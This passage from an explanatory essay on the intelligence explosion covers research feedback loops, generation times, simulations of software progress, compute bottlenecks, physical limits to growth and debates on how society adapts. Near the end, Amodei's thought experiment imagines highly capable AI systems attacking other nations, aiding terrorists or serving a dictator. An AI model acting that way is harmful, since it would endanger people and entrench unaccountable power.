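The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such a loop would accelerate for long. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he points out that fast growth today is not evidence that growth will stay fast over many orders of magnitude. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.

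Thorstad's other example is Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold, so the industry needed about 18 times as much research to keep the same pace. This decline is less damaging to a feedback loop than it may seem, because an 18-fold increase is only about four doublings of effort, while performance doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of performance, which is also the estimate in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

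Ideas can get much harder to find without stopping the loop. If chips had done all the research that improved them, r would have been about 5, and progress would have accelerated. But much of that research effort was spending on laboratories and equipment, which better thinking can't simply replace, so r for thinking alone must be lower. Thorstad is still right that r would have to stay above 1 as the good ideas run out, and past trends can't guarantee that it would.

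### Generation time

AI systems improve in steps, although the equations treat improvement as continuous. Someone has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help with the next one. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term "generation time" for the length of this cycle. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also grows in steps. If they are 30 metres apart, the howl gets louder about every tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap.

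A mathematical singularity is much harder to reach when improvement comes in discrete generations. Suppose a system starts with an ability of 1 and each generation adds the square of the current ability. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², ability becomes infinite after one unit of time. If that unit is instead a generation lasting a fixed six months, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and passes ten trillion after three years. This growth is extremely fast, but ability never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

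AI capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time between generations shrinks towards zero. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. If computers took over the research behind Moore's law, each doubling of their speed would also double the speed of research, halving the time until the next doubling. If the first doubling took two years, infinitely many would fit within four, as in Yudkowsky's later version of the scenario.

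The generation time also has to shrink fast enough. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that Solomonoff's result doesn't require speed to double with each generation. If speed grows with the square of the generation number, so that the tenth generation is 100 times as fast as the first, the generations take 2 years, then ½, then ²⁄₉, and all of them fit within 3.3 years. But if speed grows only in proportion to the generation number, so that the tenth is ten times as fast, the total time grows without limit.

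The size of each improvement barely matters. The gains can shrink with every generation, as long as their total grows without limit. Even enormous gains can't make up for a generation time that shrinks too slowly.

Real generation times can't come close to zero. Training a leading AI model takes about three months, and inventing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Some loops take only seconds, such as when a model rewrites the program that gives it tasks, but Forethought expects these loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. So a mathematical singularity is unlikely even if AI research speeds up enormously. Once the generation time can't fall any further, AI capability may keep growing exponentially at a much higher rate than before.

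### From human speed to a plateau

Forethought describes a plausible explosion in four phases. At first, people do the research, and AI capability grows exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls and growth accelerates. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

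Suppose each generation doubles ability, up to a ceiling of a trillion times the starting level. The first generation takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month.

| Phase | Pace | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | One doubling a year | Until AI starts to shorten the loop |
| Acceleration | From one doubling a year to one a month | About 9 years (24 doublings) |
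| Machine speed | One doubling a month | About a year |
| Levelling off | Slows towards zero | About half a year for most of the slowdown |

Without the minimum, all the doublings would fit within ten years. A model that predicts infinite AI ability would therefore describe this explosion well for nine years and then fail completely. The fastest growth is also brief, and raising the ceiling a thousandfold would prolong it by only ten months at machine speed. Because both the transition and the fast growth end, the explosion raises the level of AI ability but not its long-run growth rate.

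Several things could set the ceiling on AI capability. Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments to learn about the world, and can't predict a chaotic system far ahead. Well below that level, progress could stall for lack of energy or matter, or because of the limits of silicon chips or neural networks. Training data could also run short, especially for skills that people find hard to put into words. And the AI that starts the loop may have weaknesses it can't fix. Forethought warns against assuming that every explosion ends at the same level, or that whatever emerges from one will be close to omniscient.

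Some measures of ability can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. If a machine stops failing, this time becomes infinite, although the machine's success rate has only risen to 100%. METR's time horizons have a similar weakness. A system with an infinite horizon could do every kind of task in the test perfectly and still be poor at learning new skills.

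### One estimate of the burst

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, simulates the software loop. The simulation begins when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden assume that the company gets no more chips after that point and that nobody pauses the work for safety or legal checks. The results depend mainly on three estimates.

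| Estimate | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Doublings of software per doubling of research effort (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | 11 |

In the simulation, each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. The number p, with a median of 0.3, measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative, so the doublings get shorter. But r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit, so any acceleration eventually turns into a slowdown.

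Before the loop starts, software doubles every three months. With every estimate at its median, the doubling time drops immediately to about 11 days when the loop starts, and to just under 10 days after three months. By then r has fallen to 1, and progress begins to slow. The next table gives the calculated results for this case and for the lowest and highest limits. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power, so eight software doublings count as one year of ordinary progress.

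| Room for improvement (orders of magnitude) | Doublings in the first year | Doublings in the second year | Years of ordinary AI progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 11 | 26 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.9 |

Software doubled four times a year before the loop started. In the median case, the limit keeps the burst of faster doubling to about a year. The pace is almost back to four doublings a year by the second year and is slower than that in the third. Without any limit, the same starting values would produce a mathematical singularity, with infinitely many doublings in 11 months.

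Davidson and Houlden then ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from their ranges. They found about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. The chances of fitting the same progress into four months were about 40% and 10%. Fitting 30 years into one would take about 30 orders of magnitude of software improvement or a radically different approach to AI.

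In another version of the model, AI takes over research gradually over five years. This raises the chance of ten years of AI progress in one year from about 20% to about 30%, partly because this version starts with more room for improvement.

The values behind these results are rough. The best data on r come from image recognition, where software efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. Davidson and Houlden raise this to 4, because better software makes AI smarter as well as cheaper to run. They then lower it in several steps to 1.2, because the stock of chips is fixed and the easiest improvements will be gone by the time the loop starts. Each step is reasonable, but an error in one of them could easily move r below 1.

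The limit on how efficiently AI can learn is even less certain. By one estimate, a person uses about 10^24 calculations to learn over a lifetime. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to automate research will need about 10^28, so AI could become about 4 orders of magnitude more efficient before it matched human learning. They widen this to between 2 and 6, then add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on human learning. They see room for these improvements partly because the brain has far more connections than one lifetime of experience can train well, and because students spend little of their time on excellent teaching material.

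Critics say these last numbers are guesses. The paper estimates that better teaching material could make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient, but gives no reason why the gain couldn't be 3,000-fold or three-million-fold. Davidson agrees that this part is especially speculative, since he got the figures by asking people with relevant expertise to guess. He argues that the figures are still somewhat informative, and that r could fall below 1 long before software reaches any limit.

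When he raised the highest possible limit by six orders of magnitude, the chance of making three years' progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of making ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points. So the guess about the limit affects the estimated chance of a very large explosion much more than that of a modest one.

### Too few chips for the experiments

A shortage of computing power could end the burst earlier. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers have to train models and compare the results, which takes chips. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make this objection in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They think research needs both thinking and experiments, and that more of one can only partly replace the other.

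Erdil and Barnett point out that AI has had both the fastest software progress of any field they studied and the fastest growth in computing power for experiments. Each has recently grown three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that the experiments matter. Economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of 0.7 in US manufacturing. Erdil and Barnett argue that if AI research is similar, the software loop would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold. They also note that decades of automating programming work haven't caused an explosion in research. They admit that all this evidence is weak.

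Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, works through the objection with the CES formula from the first section. With equal weights, the speed of software progress is

Y = [½C^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where C is computing power and L is research labour, and both start at 1. Suppose ρ is −0.2, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.83. As L becomes very large, L^(−0.2) shrinks to zero. With C still at 1, the formula becomes Y = (½)^(−5), which is 32. An unlimited number of perfect researchers could therefore make software progress 32 times as fast as today, but no faster.

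| Research labour | Speed if ρ = −0.4 | Speed if ρ = −0.2 | Speed if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 times | 24 times | 1,000 times |
| Unlimited | 5.7 times | 32 times | Unlimited |

The three columns are hard to tell apart while labour is only ten times its starting level, so a company might not notice the bottleneck until late. The values in the columns are also limits on speed, and progress would slow from those limits as ideas got harder to find.

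The manufacturing estimate is close to the −0.4 column. Davidson and Houlden's simulation uses ρ = 0, so their probabilities of 60% and 20% assume no hard bottleneck. Davidson thinks this is slightly too optimistic and that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

He gives several reasons not to apply the manufacturing figures directly. They typically come from data in which the ratio of workers to machines varied only about twofold, while the loop could multiply research labour a millionfold. They measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers smarter or faster at thinking. Bottlenecks also tend to look weaker in estimates over longer periods, because firms learn to organise their work around whatever is plentiful. AI systems that think very fast might make that adjustment in days or weeks.

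Davidson's best argument is that when AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic could object that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that efficiency doesn't provide more of those. If so, software progress should have slowed over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips and researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size. Davidson sees no sign of such a slowdown.

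This reply weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it. Companies bought huge numbers of chips during that decade, so nobody has seen how well AI research goes when the stock of chips stays constant. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of the CES formula to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their data are much more relevant than factory data. But none of these companies had a thousand times as many researchers as its chips could support, so predicting an explosion from the data still requires a long extrapolation.

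Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance that software alone increases effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its software, by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year. He published this a few months before his simulation with Houlden, and the two measure success differently, so they aren't directly comparable. Erdil and Barnett consider a software-only explosion unlikely.

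### More chips after better software

A plateau in software progress could be temporary. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, adds two slower feedback loops to the software one. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, AI and robots build more chip factories. The paper estimates how likely progress is to accelerate once each set of loops runs without people, and how far it could go.

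| Loops that AI runs | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Software and chip design | Many months to print new chips | About 75% | About 18 |
| Software, chip design and chip production | Years to build factories | About 90% | About 23 |

The last figure counts only energy that people could capture on Earth. The estimates in both columns are very rough, and the probabilities don't account for regulation or war.

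Chip production has the best chance of accelerating because it depends least on new ideas. Machines that build more machines can keep growth exponential, as in the models of a fully automated economy. Any improvement in the robots or chips then speeds up that growth, unless materials become too scarce.

In one of the paper's scenarios, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down. AI progress could seem to be over for a while, until automated chip design and chip factories start a new acceleration, slow at first but eventually extremely fast. In another scenario, software never explodes by itself, and progress speeds up only when the feedback loops in software, chip design and chip production work together. In a third, the software explosion goes so far that the resulting AI can shorten the delays in chip design and construction before anyone notices a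 slowdown.

An early plateau would therefore be weak evidence that the singularity had been brief. It matters more whether AI and robots can increase the supply of chips without people. If they can, the software burst may be just the first and smallest of several. Otherwise, computing power will grow only as fast as human workers can build factories and power stations, and a software burst may well fade as it does in Davidson and Houlden's simulations.

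### How much AI research AI does today

AI already does much of the work in this loop. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it adopted in May 2026. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they need independent confirmation.

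Even if the 26% is accurate, the effect on speed could be small. Suppose Claude did this work instantly and as well as people, and Anthropic's staff moved to the other 74%. If the mix of tasks stayed the same, research would go about 35% faster, since 1/0.74 is 1.35. If Claude's share were 90%, research would go ten times as fast. Most of the speed-up comes from the last tasks to be automated, as in the models of the wider economy, so Claude's share could have risen rapidly with little visible acceleration so far.

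The remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) by giving AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both of the results they assessed. OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern" that can handle well-defined tasks of a few days. But according to Help Net Security (September 2026), its agents needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), sees no upward trend in how well OpenAI's models do on real research tasks.

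The loop is running, but it still depends on people, and the steady rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index suggests that it hasn't yet changed the overall pace much. Even a clear acceleration wouldn't show how far growth will go. If ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, ability would still be finite on every date, though many people would conclude from the first three months that it was heading for infinity. Forethought suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times. The acceleration can continue as long as those times keep falling, but once they stop falling, growth is probably close to its top speed.

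## Physical limits and the end of fast growth

Better software, better chips and self-copying factories could each prolong an explosion, but all of them need energy and matter. At today's growth rates, the physical limits on both are centuries away, but if energy use doubled every year, then after about 13 years the economy would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

### Doublings before the limit

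If an economy can grow by a factor of R before it hits a limit, and doubles every D years, it gets there after

T = D × log₂R

years, where log₂R is the number of doublings that multiply to R. Halving the doubling time halves the time left, while a limit a thousand times higher adds only ten doublings.

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky (2021) applies this reasoning to ordinary growth. At 2% a year the economy doubles every 35 years, so after 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. By the same reasoning, he estimates that an economy that doubles every year could keep growing at that rate for at most about 250 years, and one that doubles every month for about 20 years.

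Even these figures are generous, since light travels only 250 light years in 250 years and the galaxy is over 100,000 light years across. Growth would reach the limits on energy sooner. People use about 2 × 10^13 watts, and the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries nearly 9,000 times as much. Energy use could therefore double about 13 times before it matched that sunlight, and about 44 times before it matched the Sun's whole output. Erdil and Besiroglu's lower figure for sunlight, a thousand times current use, would allow about 10 doublings instead of 13.

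| Growth | All sunlight reaching the Earth | Whole output of the Sun | One of today's economies per atom in the galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 300 years | 1,000 years | 5,500 years |
| 30% a year | 35 years | 120 years | 610 years |
| Doubling every year | 13 years | 44 years | 230 years |
| Doubling every month | 1 year | 4 years | 19 years |

The two energy columns assume that the economy always needs the same energy per unit of output, and the last column ignores travel time.

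Greater efficiency would let growth continue for somewhat longer. In *Limits to economic growth*, a commentary in Nature Physics, Murphy (2022) splits the world's recent growth of about 3% a year into roughly 2% more energy and 1% more output per unit of energy. He expects these efficiency gains to fade. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90% of their energy into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. Chips and AI software have far more room to improve. But even if everything became a thousand times as efficient, an economy that doubled every year would use up the gain in a decade.

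Heat is a separate problem. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. The power it radiates is

P = AσT⁴,

where A is the Earth's surface area, σ is a physical constant and T is the temperature in kelvin, before Murphy adds 33 degrees for the greenhouse effect. The planet warms until P equals the sunlight it absorbs plus the heat people produce. If energy use grows by 2.3% a year, the surface reaches the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. By the same formula, ten doublings of today's energy use would warm the surface by about 10°C, and fewer than 14 would boil the oceans.

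Solar panels on the ground add little to this heat, because the Earth would absorb most of the sunlight they collect anyway. The limit applies mainly to nuclear power and to energy collected in space and sent to Earth. Industry could avoid this limit by leaving the planet, but that would be an enormous project. On his blog Do the Math, Murphy considers surrounding the Sun with solar panels at the Earth's distance. A shell only four millimetres thick would take as much material as the whole Earth. A shell closer to the Sun would need less, but the 44 years in the table is still based on the assumption that builders could double their work every year until the end.

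### Beyond the Sun

An economy that already uses the Sun's whole output has to reach other stars to keep growing at a similar efficiency. (It might also learn to turn matter into energy faster than the Sun does, but then it would run out of fuel sooner.) Nothing travels faster than light, so after t years of expansion it can occupy at most a sphere with the volume

V = (4/3)π(ct)³,

where c is the speed of light. The volume's percentage growth rate is

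(dV/dt)/V = 3/t.

If resources are spread evenly through space, growth can be at most 3% a year after 100 years of expansion, 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.0003% after a million. Each time the volume reached doubles, the time since expansion began grows by a factor of 1.26, the cube root of 2. After a century of expansion, the next doubling takes 26 years, and after a thousand years it takes 260. Unlike in hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes longer than the last, so the economy could grow forever while its growth rate fell towards zero.

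Real expansion would be slower still, because ships can't reach the speed of light. The disc of our galaxy is also only about 1,000 light years thick, so past a certain distance the number of stars within reach grows with the square of time instead of the cube. Murphy calculates that if energy use grew 2.3% a year, people would need the output of all the galaxy's stars 1,100 years after needing all of the Sun's. They couldn't reach most of those stars in that time, because even light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

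### How fast growth meets a limit

Fast growth leaves little time to notice a limit. If energy use doubled every year, an economy that needed the Sun's entire output would have used half of it one year earlier and only about 0.1% ten years earlier.

Murphy warns that growth tends to overshoot a limit when the damage takes time to show. Suppose a new industrial process causes pollution that nobody detects for ten years. By then, an economy growing 3% a year is a third larger, and one that doubles every year is about a thousand times as large. Fast growth could therefore end in a collapse, as in Roodman's model of an economy that depletes its resources, even where slower growth would have levelled off. A shortage that raises prices early is less dangerous, because firms slow down or find substitutes before the resource runs out.

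Murphy doesn't expect energy use to come close to these limits. He thinks it will probably stop growing within decades, because most past growth depended on fossil fuels, which can't be replaced once burned. A large enough expansion of solar or nuclear power would prove that forecast wrong, but the limits on sunlight and waste heat would still hold, because they apply to any technology.

### Can value grow without matter?

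The main objection to this arithmetic is that economic output isn't a physical quantity. In 2009, Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that growth couldn't continue at familiar rates for another ten thousand years. The economist Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib that year that "Economics is about value, not matter". He argued that if people accept vivid virtual goods as substitutes for real ones, everyone could rule a simulated utopia despite a shortage of atoms.

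In his reply, *Limits To Growth*, Hanson calculates that if the world economy kept doubling every 15 years, it would grow by a factor of 10^200 in ten thousand years. There are about 10^70 atoms within a million light years, so each would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living, or one person with a standard of living 10^140 times as high. Hanson considers it physically impossible for an atom to support that many people.

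Hanson tests the second with a bet. Suppose a woman living at subsistence level values income by its square root, so a hundredfold rise makes her life ten times as good. She can accept today's average income, which is 20 times subsistence, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and receive 10^140 times her present income only if every die shows a 1. By the square-root rule, the average income would make her life about 4.5 times as good, and winning the bet would make it 10^70 times as good. Her chance of winning is 1 in 10^69, so the bet is worth ten times her present life and she should roll the dice. Hanson thinks no human experience could be good enough to justify such a bet.

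In *Robin's Atoms*, Caplan countered with a universe that contains one person and one perfect virtual reality machine. Whatever this person thinks of happens, and Caplan asked why we shouldn't call him infinitely better off than we are. Hanson replied by asking whether someone with an ordinary income would give up half of it for an arbitrarily small chance of living like that. Anyone who would refuse puts a finite value on that life.

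Karnofsky tries to make the objection as plausible as he can in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. He then imagines one person for every atom in the galaxy, each living a whole year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach that total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this moves the date by only about 115 years.) After another 1,200 years, each of those perfect years would have to be 20 billion times better. He concedes that this does not prove that such growth is impossible.

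Both replies are about how much better life could get, which growth statistics don't exactly measure. Statisticians compare each year's output with the previous year's and multiply the ratios together. If tastes kept changing, people might always prefer this year's virtual worlds to last year's by enough to record 2% growth, even though nobody would ever accept Hanson's dice gamble. Karnofsky sets this possibility aside by assuming that 2% growth means 2% more of whatever is really valuable.

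Murphy replies that spending on physical goods can't fall below some minimum share of the economy. He imagines that physical production stops growing when it makes up half of the economy, while total output continues to grow by 2.3% a year, or tenfold a century. Physical goods would be only 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food, energy and materials would then cost almost nothing, even though their supply was fixed and everyone needed them, so one person could buy them all and raise the price. If the minimum share were a quarter, for example, the economy would double once more after physical growth ended and then stop growing.

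The economist Noah Smith had attacked an earlier version of this argument in a post he later republished on his blog Noahpinion. He pointed out that air is vital and finite, yet it is free and nobody tries to buy it all up, since anyone who tried would drive up the price and probably lose money. Smith is right that buying up all of a resource would usually fail. But air is free because there is far more of it than people need, while Murphy is describing resources that people already use to the limit.

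The dispute is over whether matter is a bottleneck, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between physical and virtual goods is below 1. Rich countries spend a much smaller share of their income on food than they did two centuries ago, which shows that a vital good can become a small part of the economy, but not that its share can shrink forever.

Smith also expects growth to end, but for a different reason. He thinks people will eventually learn to change their own desires, and once they are completely satisfied they will have no reason to want more.

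The objection works better for slow growth than for fast growth. Virtual goods might well add 1% a year to the value of output for a very long time. But if output doubled every month, it would grow by Hanson's factor of 10^200 in 55 years. To defend growth at that speed, Caplan would have to claim that life could become 10^200 times as valuable within one lifetime, even though there would be hardly any time to reach new matter.

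### Technological maturity

Growth could also slow because there was little left to invent. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes the technological completion conjecture, which says that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where people pour determines which corners fill first, but the whole box fills up if they keep pouring. The full box represents technological maturity, when nearly every physically possible and useful technology exists.

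The conjecture could be false if some technology is possible in principle but too difficult for anyone ever to develop. It also sets no date, so slow research would eventually produce the same technologies as a singularity. On this view, a singularity mainly changes when people reach technological maturity. How they use their new capabilities may still depend on the order in which they develop them, and on laws, culture and chance.

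Bostrom sorts scenarios for the long-term future into four types: extinction, repeated collapse and recovery, a plateau, and a "posthuman" condition. The last includes changes such as vastly longer lives, a much larger population, or nearly complete control over what people see and feel. Humanity could reach that condition quickly, through a singularity, or gradually.

Bostrom's plateau lies much lower than technological maturity: technology stops improving before it fundamentally changes the human condition. He considers this relatively unlikely, because the laws of physics appear to allow more advanced technology and people can usually solve a hard problem in enough small steps. People could also decide to stop, but every country would have to stop permanently. He concedes that a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance might achieve this.

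Output could keep growing after technology matured, because a civilisation with nothing left to invent could still occupy new stars. Its growth rate would be at most 3/t, where t is the time since it began expanding. The full path after a singularity might therefore be a few decades of very fast growth, a slowdown as technology matured, and then an expansion with a steadily falling growth rate.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do in such a "solved world", assuming everything goes well. Nobody would need human work for any practical purpose, and people could redesign human nature. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that even self-improvement would lose its point, because tiny machines could exercise people's muscles while they slept and AI could edit knowledge directly into their brains.

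Bostrom is fairly optimistic about such lives. He thinks people could enjoy intense beauty and take on challenges that AI designed for them, and that loving what is good might give life meaning even for someone who can't add to it. Such a world could therefore be full of new games, friendships and works of art while its technology hardly changed. Its values and institutions might also become fixed, but that wouldn't follow from the lack of technological change.

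### Discovery without end

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that progress never reaches a finished state. He thinks people can achieve anything the laws of physics don't forbid, provided they know how. Every solution reveals new problems, in his view, and even our best explanations contain errors that someone can correct. He concludes that people will always be near the beginning of what they could know.

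History gives some reason to distrust claims that science is almost complete. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson thought that most of the great underlying principles of physics were probably firmly established. Physicists developed relativity and quantum mechanics over the next three decades.

There are also far more possible arrangements of atoms than there are atoms. A pack of 52 cards can be ordered in about 8 × 10^67 ways, a number approaching that of the atoms in the galaxy. A shortage of atoms would not stop people from finding new melodies, proofs or molecules.

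But even if Deutsch is right about discovery, fast growth could still end. A civilisation with a fixed supply of energy can do only a fixed amount of research each year. Suppose it makes a thousand discoveries a year forever. The total never stops growing, but its growth rate after t years is 1/t, which is 1% after 100 years and 0.1% after 1,000. To keep growth at 3%, each year's discoveries would have to matter more than those of the year before, without limit. Unending discovery is also compatible with Bostrom's conjecture, which is about basic capabilities, such as curing a disease or reaching another star. People could have all of those and still be learning new mathematics.

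Hanson and Deutsch differ most on whether later discoveries will matter as much as earlier ones. Hanson expects people to eventually learn nearly everything worth knowing about how to arrange atoms. Deutsch thinks nobody can say what is worth knowing before someone has discovered it. If Deutsch is right, a second singularity could follow a long period of slow change, but the speed of light would still limit how much matter and energy it could use.

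### The dream time

Hanson uses these limits to argue that our era is an exception. *This is the Dream Time* takes its title from the Aboriginal Australian idea of a time that established the laws and values of later societies. Hanson expects our distant descendants to live in an enormous number of scattered societies that change very slowly and rarely make important discoveries. He thinks their world will resemble that of our hunting ancestors in these respects, and that the few centuries of rapid growth in between will look very strange to them.

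He also expects most of them to be poor, for Malthusian reasons. Income per person can rise only while output grows faster than population. On the most generous assumptions, an expanding civilisation's growth falls below 1% a year after 300 years. If a few groups keep having enough children to grow by 1% a year, they eventually outnumber everyone else, and income per person falls towards subsistence. The demographic transition that ended the population explosion would then be temporary.

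Poverty is a much less certain prediction than slow growth. Hanson allows that strong central controls could prevent poverty, and a reader of his post doubted that future societies would let people have as many children as they liked. Slow growth requires only that the matter and energy within reach are finite and that virtual goods can't make up for that limit indefinitely.

Hanson calls our era a dream time because wealth protects people from the consequences of false beliefs. A farmer near starvation may lose her children if she is wrong about crops, while someone with savings can hold odd beliefs for decades and live well. He therefore thinks people make unusually deluded choices at a time when those choices may permanently change what their descendants can do. On his account, this short era could matter more to the distant future than the long ones after it.

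How short the period of fast growth seems depends on the time scale. Bostrom compresses the Earth's history into one year, in which farming began a little over a minute ago and the Industrial Revolution less than two seconds ago. On that scale, a thousand more years of 3% growth would take seven seconds, and 44 years of annual doublings would take a third of a second. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky explains that he tries to look at history as an observer billions of years old might. To such an observer, even today's growth has only just begun. But a woman who was 30 when the annual doublings started would be 74 when the economy needed the whole output of the Sun, and her grandchildren would have grown up without seeing slower growth.

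## Whether society would settle when growth slows

Slow growth doesn't by itself make a society stable. Output per head in England barely grew between 1086 and 1700, yet in that time the English fought the Wars of the Roses, broke with the Catholic Church and beheaded a king. Institutions can also last through fast growth, as Britain's welfare state has since 1948. Daily life, institutions and the distribution of power could each settle before or after growth slows, or never settle.

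### Getting used to wonders

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argues that people get used to new technology almost as fast as it appears. They were amazed when AI wrote a good paragraph, and soon they wondered when it would write a good novel. In his words, "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and people to find new things to do, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. He also expects that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He thinks the social contract will change gradually, and that people will see how much it has changed only after a few decades.

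Altman expects technological progress to keep accelerating, so he is describing adaptation to change that never stops. Fortune reports that in July 2026 he was already thinking about what comes after superintelligent AI.

Altman writes that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", which is true of any exponential curve. If AI ability doubles every year, it will be 32 times today's level in five years and was a thirty-second of it five years ago. The same ratios would hold in 2030 and 2040, so steady exponential growth might feel equally manageable in every decade. But if the growth rate itself rises, as Altman expects, each five-year period will bring a larger change than the last. Once ability doubles every month, the 32-fold change will take five months, less time than it takes to train for most new jobs.

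The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that most people who are "used to" AI are simply ignoring it. That is much harder for someone whose employer has replaced her with AI. People can also get used to conditions that serve them badly. British workers lived with factories for decades before their wages caught up with output, so adaptation in daily life is weak evidence that institutions have adapted too.

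### A rite of passage

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects a much rougher transition. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls it a rite of passage with a "hugely better world on the other side". Unlike Platt, who also compared it to adolescence in 1965, Amodei thinks the hardest years are about to begin. He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appear in one country in about 2027. They might attack everyone else, help terrorists, serve a dictator, or just do everyone's job. He thinks humanity has good odds if it acts carefully.

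Amodei distinguishes a temporary problem with jobs from one that could last. When machines took over farm work, people moved to factories and later to offices, because farming had used only some of their abilities. Amodei predicts that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. If speed were the only problem, the change would be painful, but workers could still adjust. But AI might also learn the jobs that displaced workers would move to, and companies train each new model on the tasks that the last one failed. In that case the labour market might never recover as it did after the decline of farming. Amodei expects AI to be able to do everything eventually, and sees remedies such as higher taxes on the rich as ways to gain time.

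Ordinary people's loss of political power could last too. Governments now depend on their citizens' work, and dictators depend on soldiers and police who may refuse an order. If machines replaced these workers, soldiers and police, ordinary people would have much less leverage. Amodei worries that a dictatorship with powerful AI would be extremely hard to overthrow, even if foreign rivals were just as strong, because its citizens would have no such AI to defend themselves.

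The comparison with adolescence suggests that the danger will pass. Parents can expect a difficult teenager to settle down because they have seen many others do so, but nobody has seen another civilisation do the same.

### Does the danger pass?

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord makes the fullest case that society could settle. He argues that humanity entered a dangerous period with the first atomic test in 1945. Philosophers often call this period the "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) over the next century at about one in six, with natural disasters accounting for only about one in 10,000. He thinks a risk that high can't last more than a few centuries, because people will either reduce it or succumb to it.

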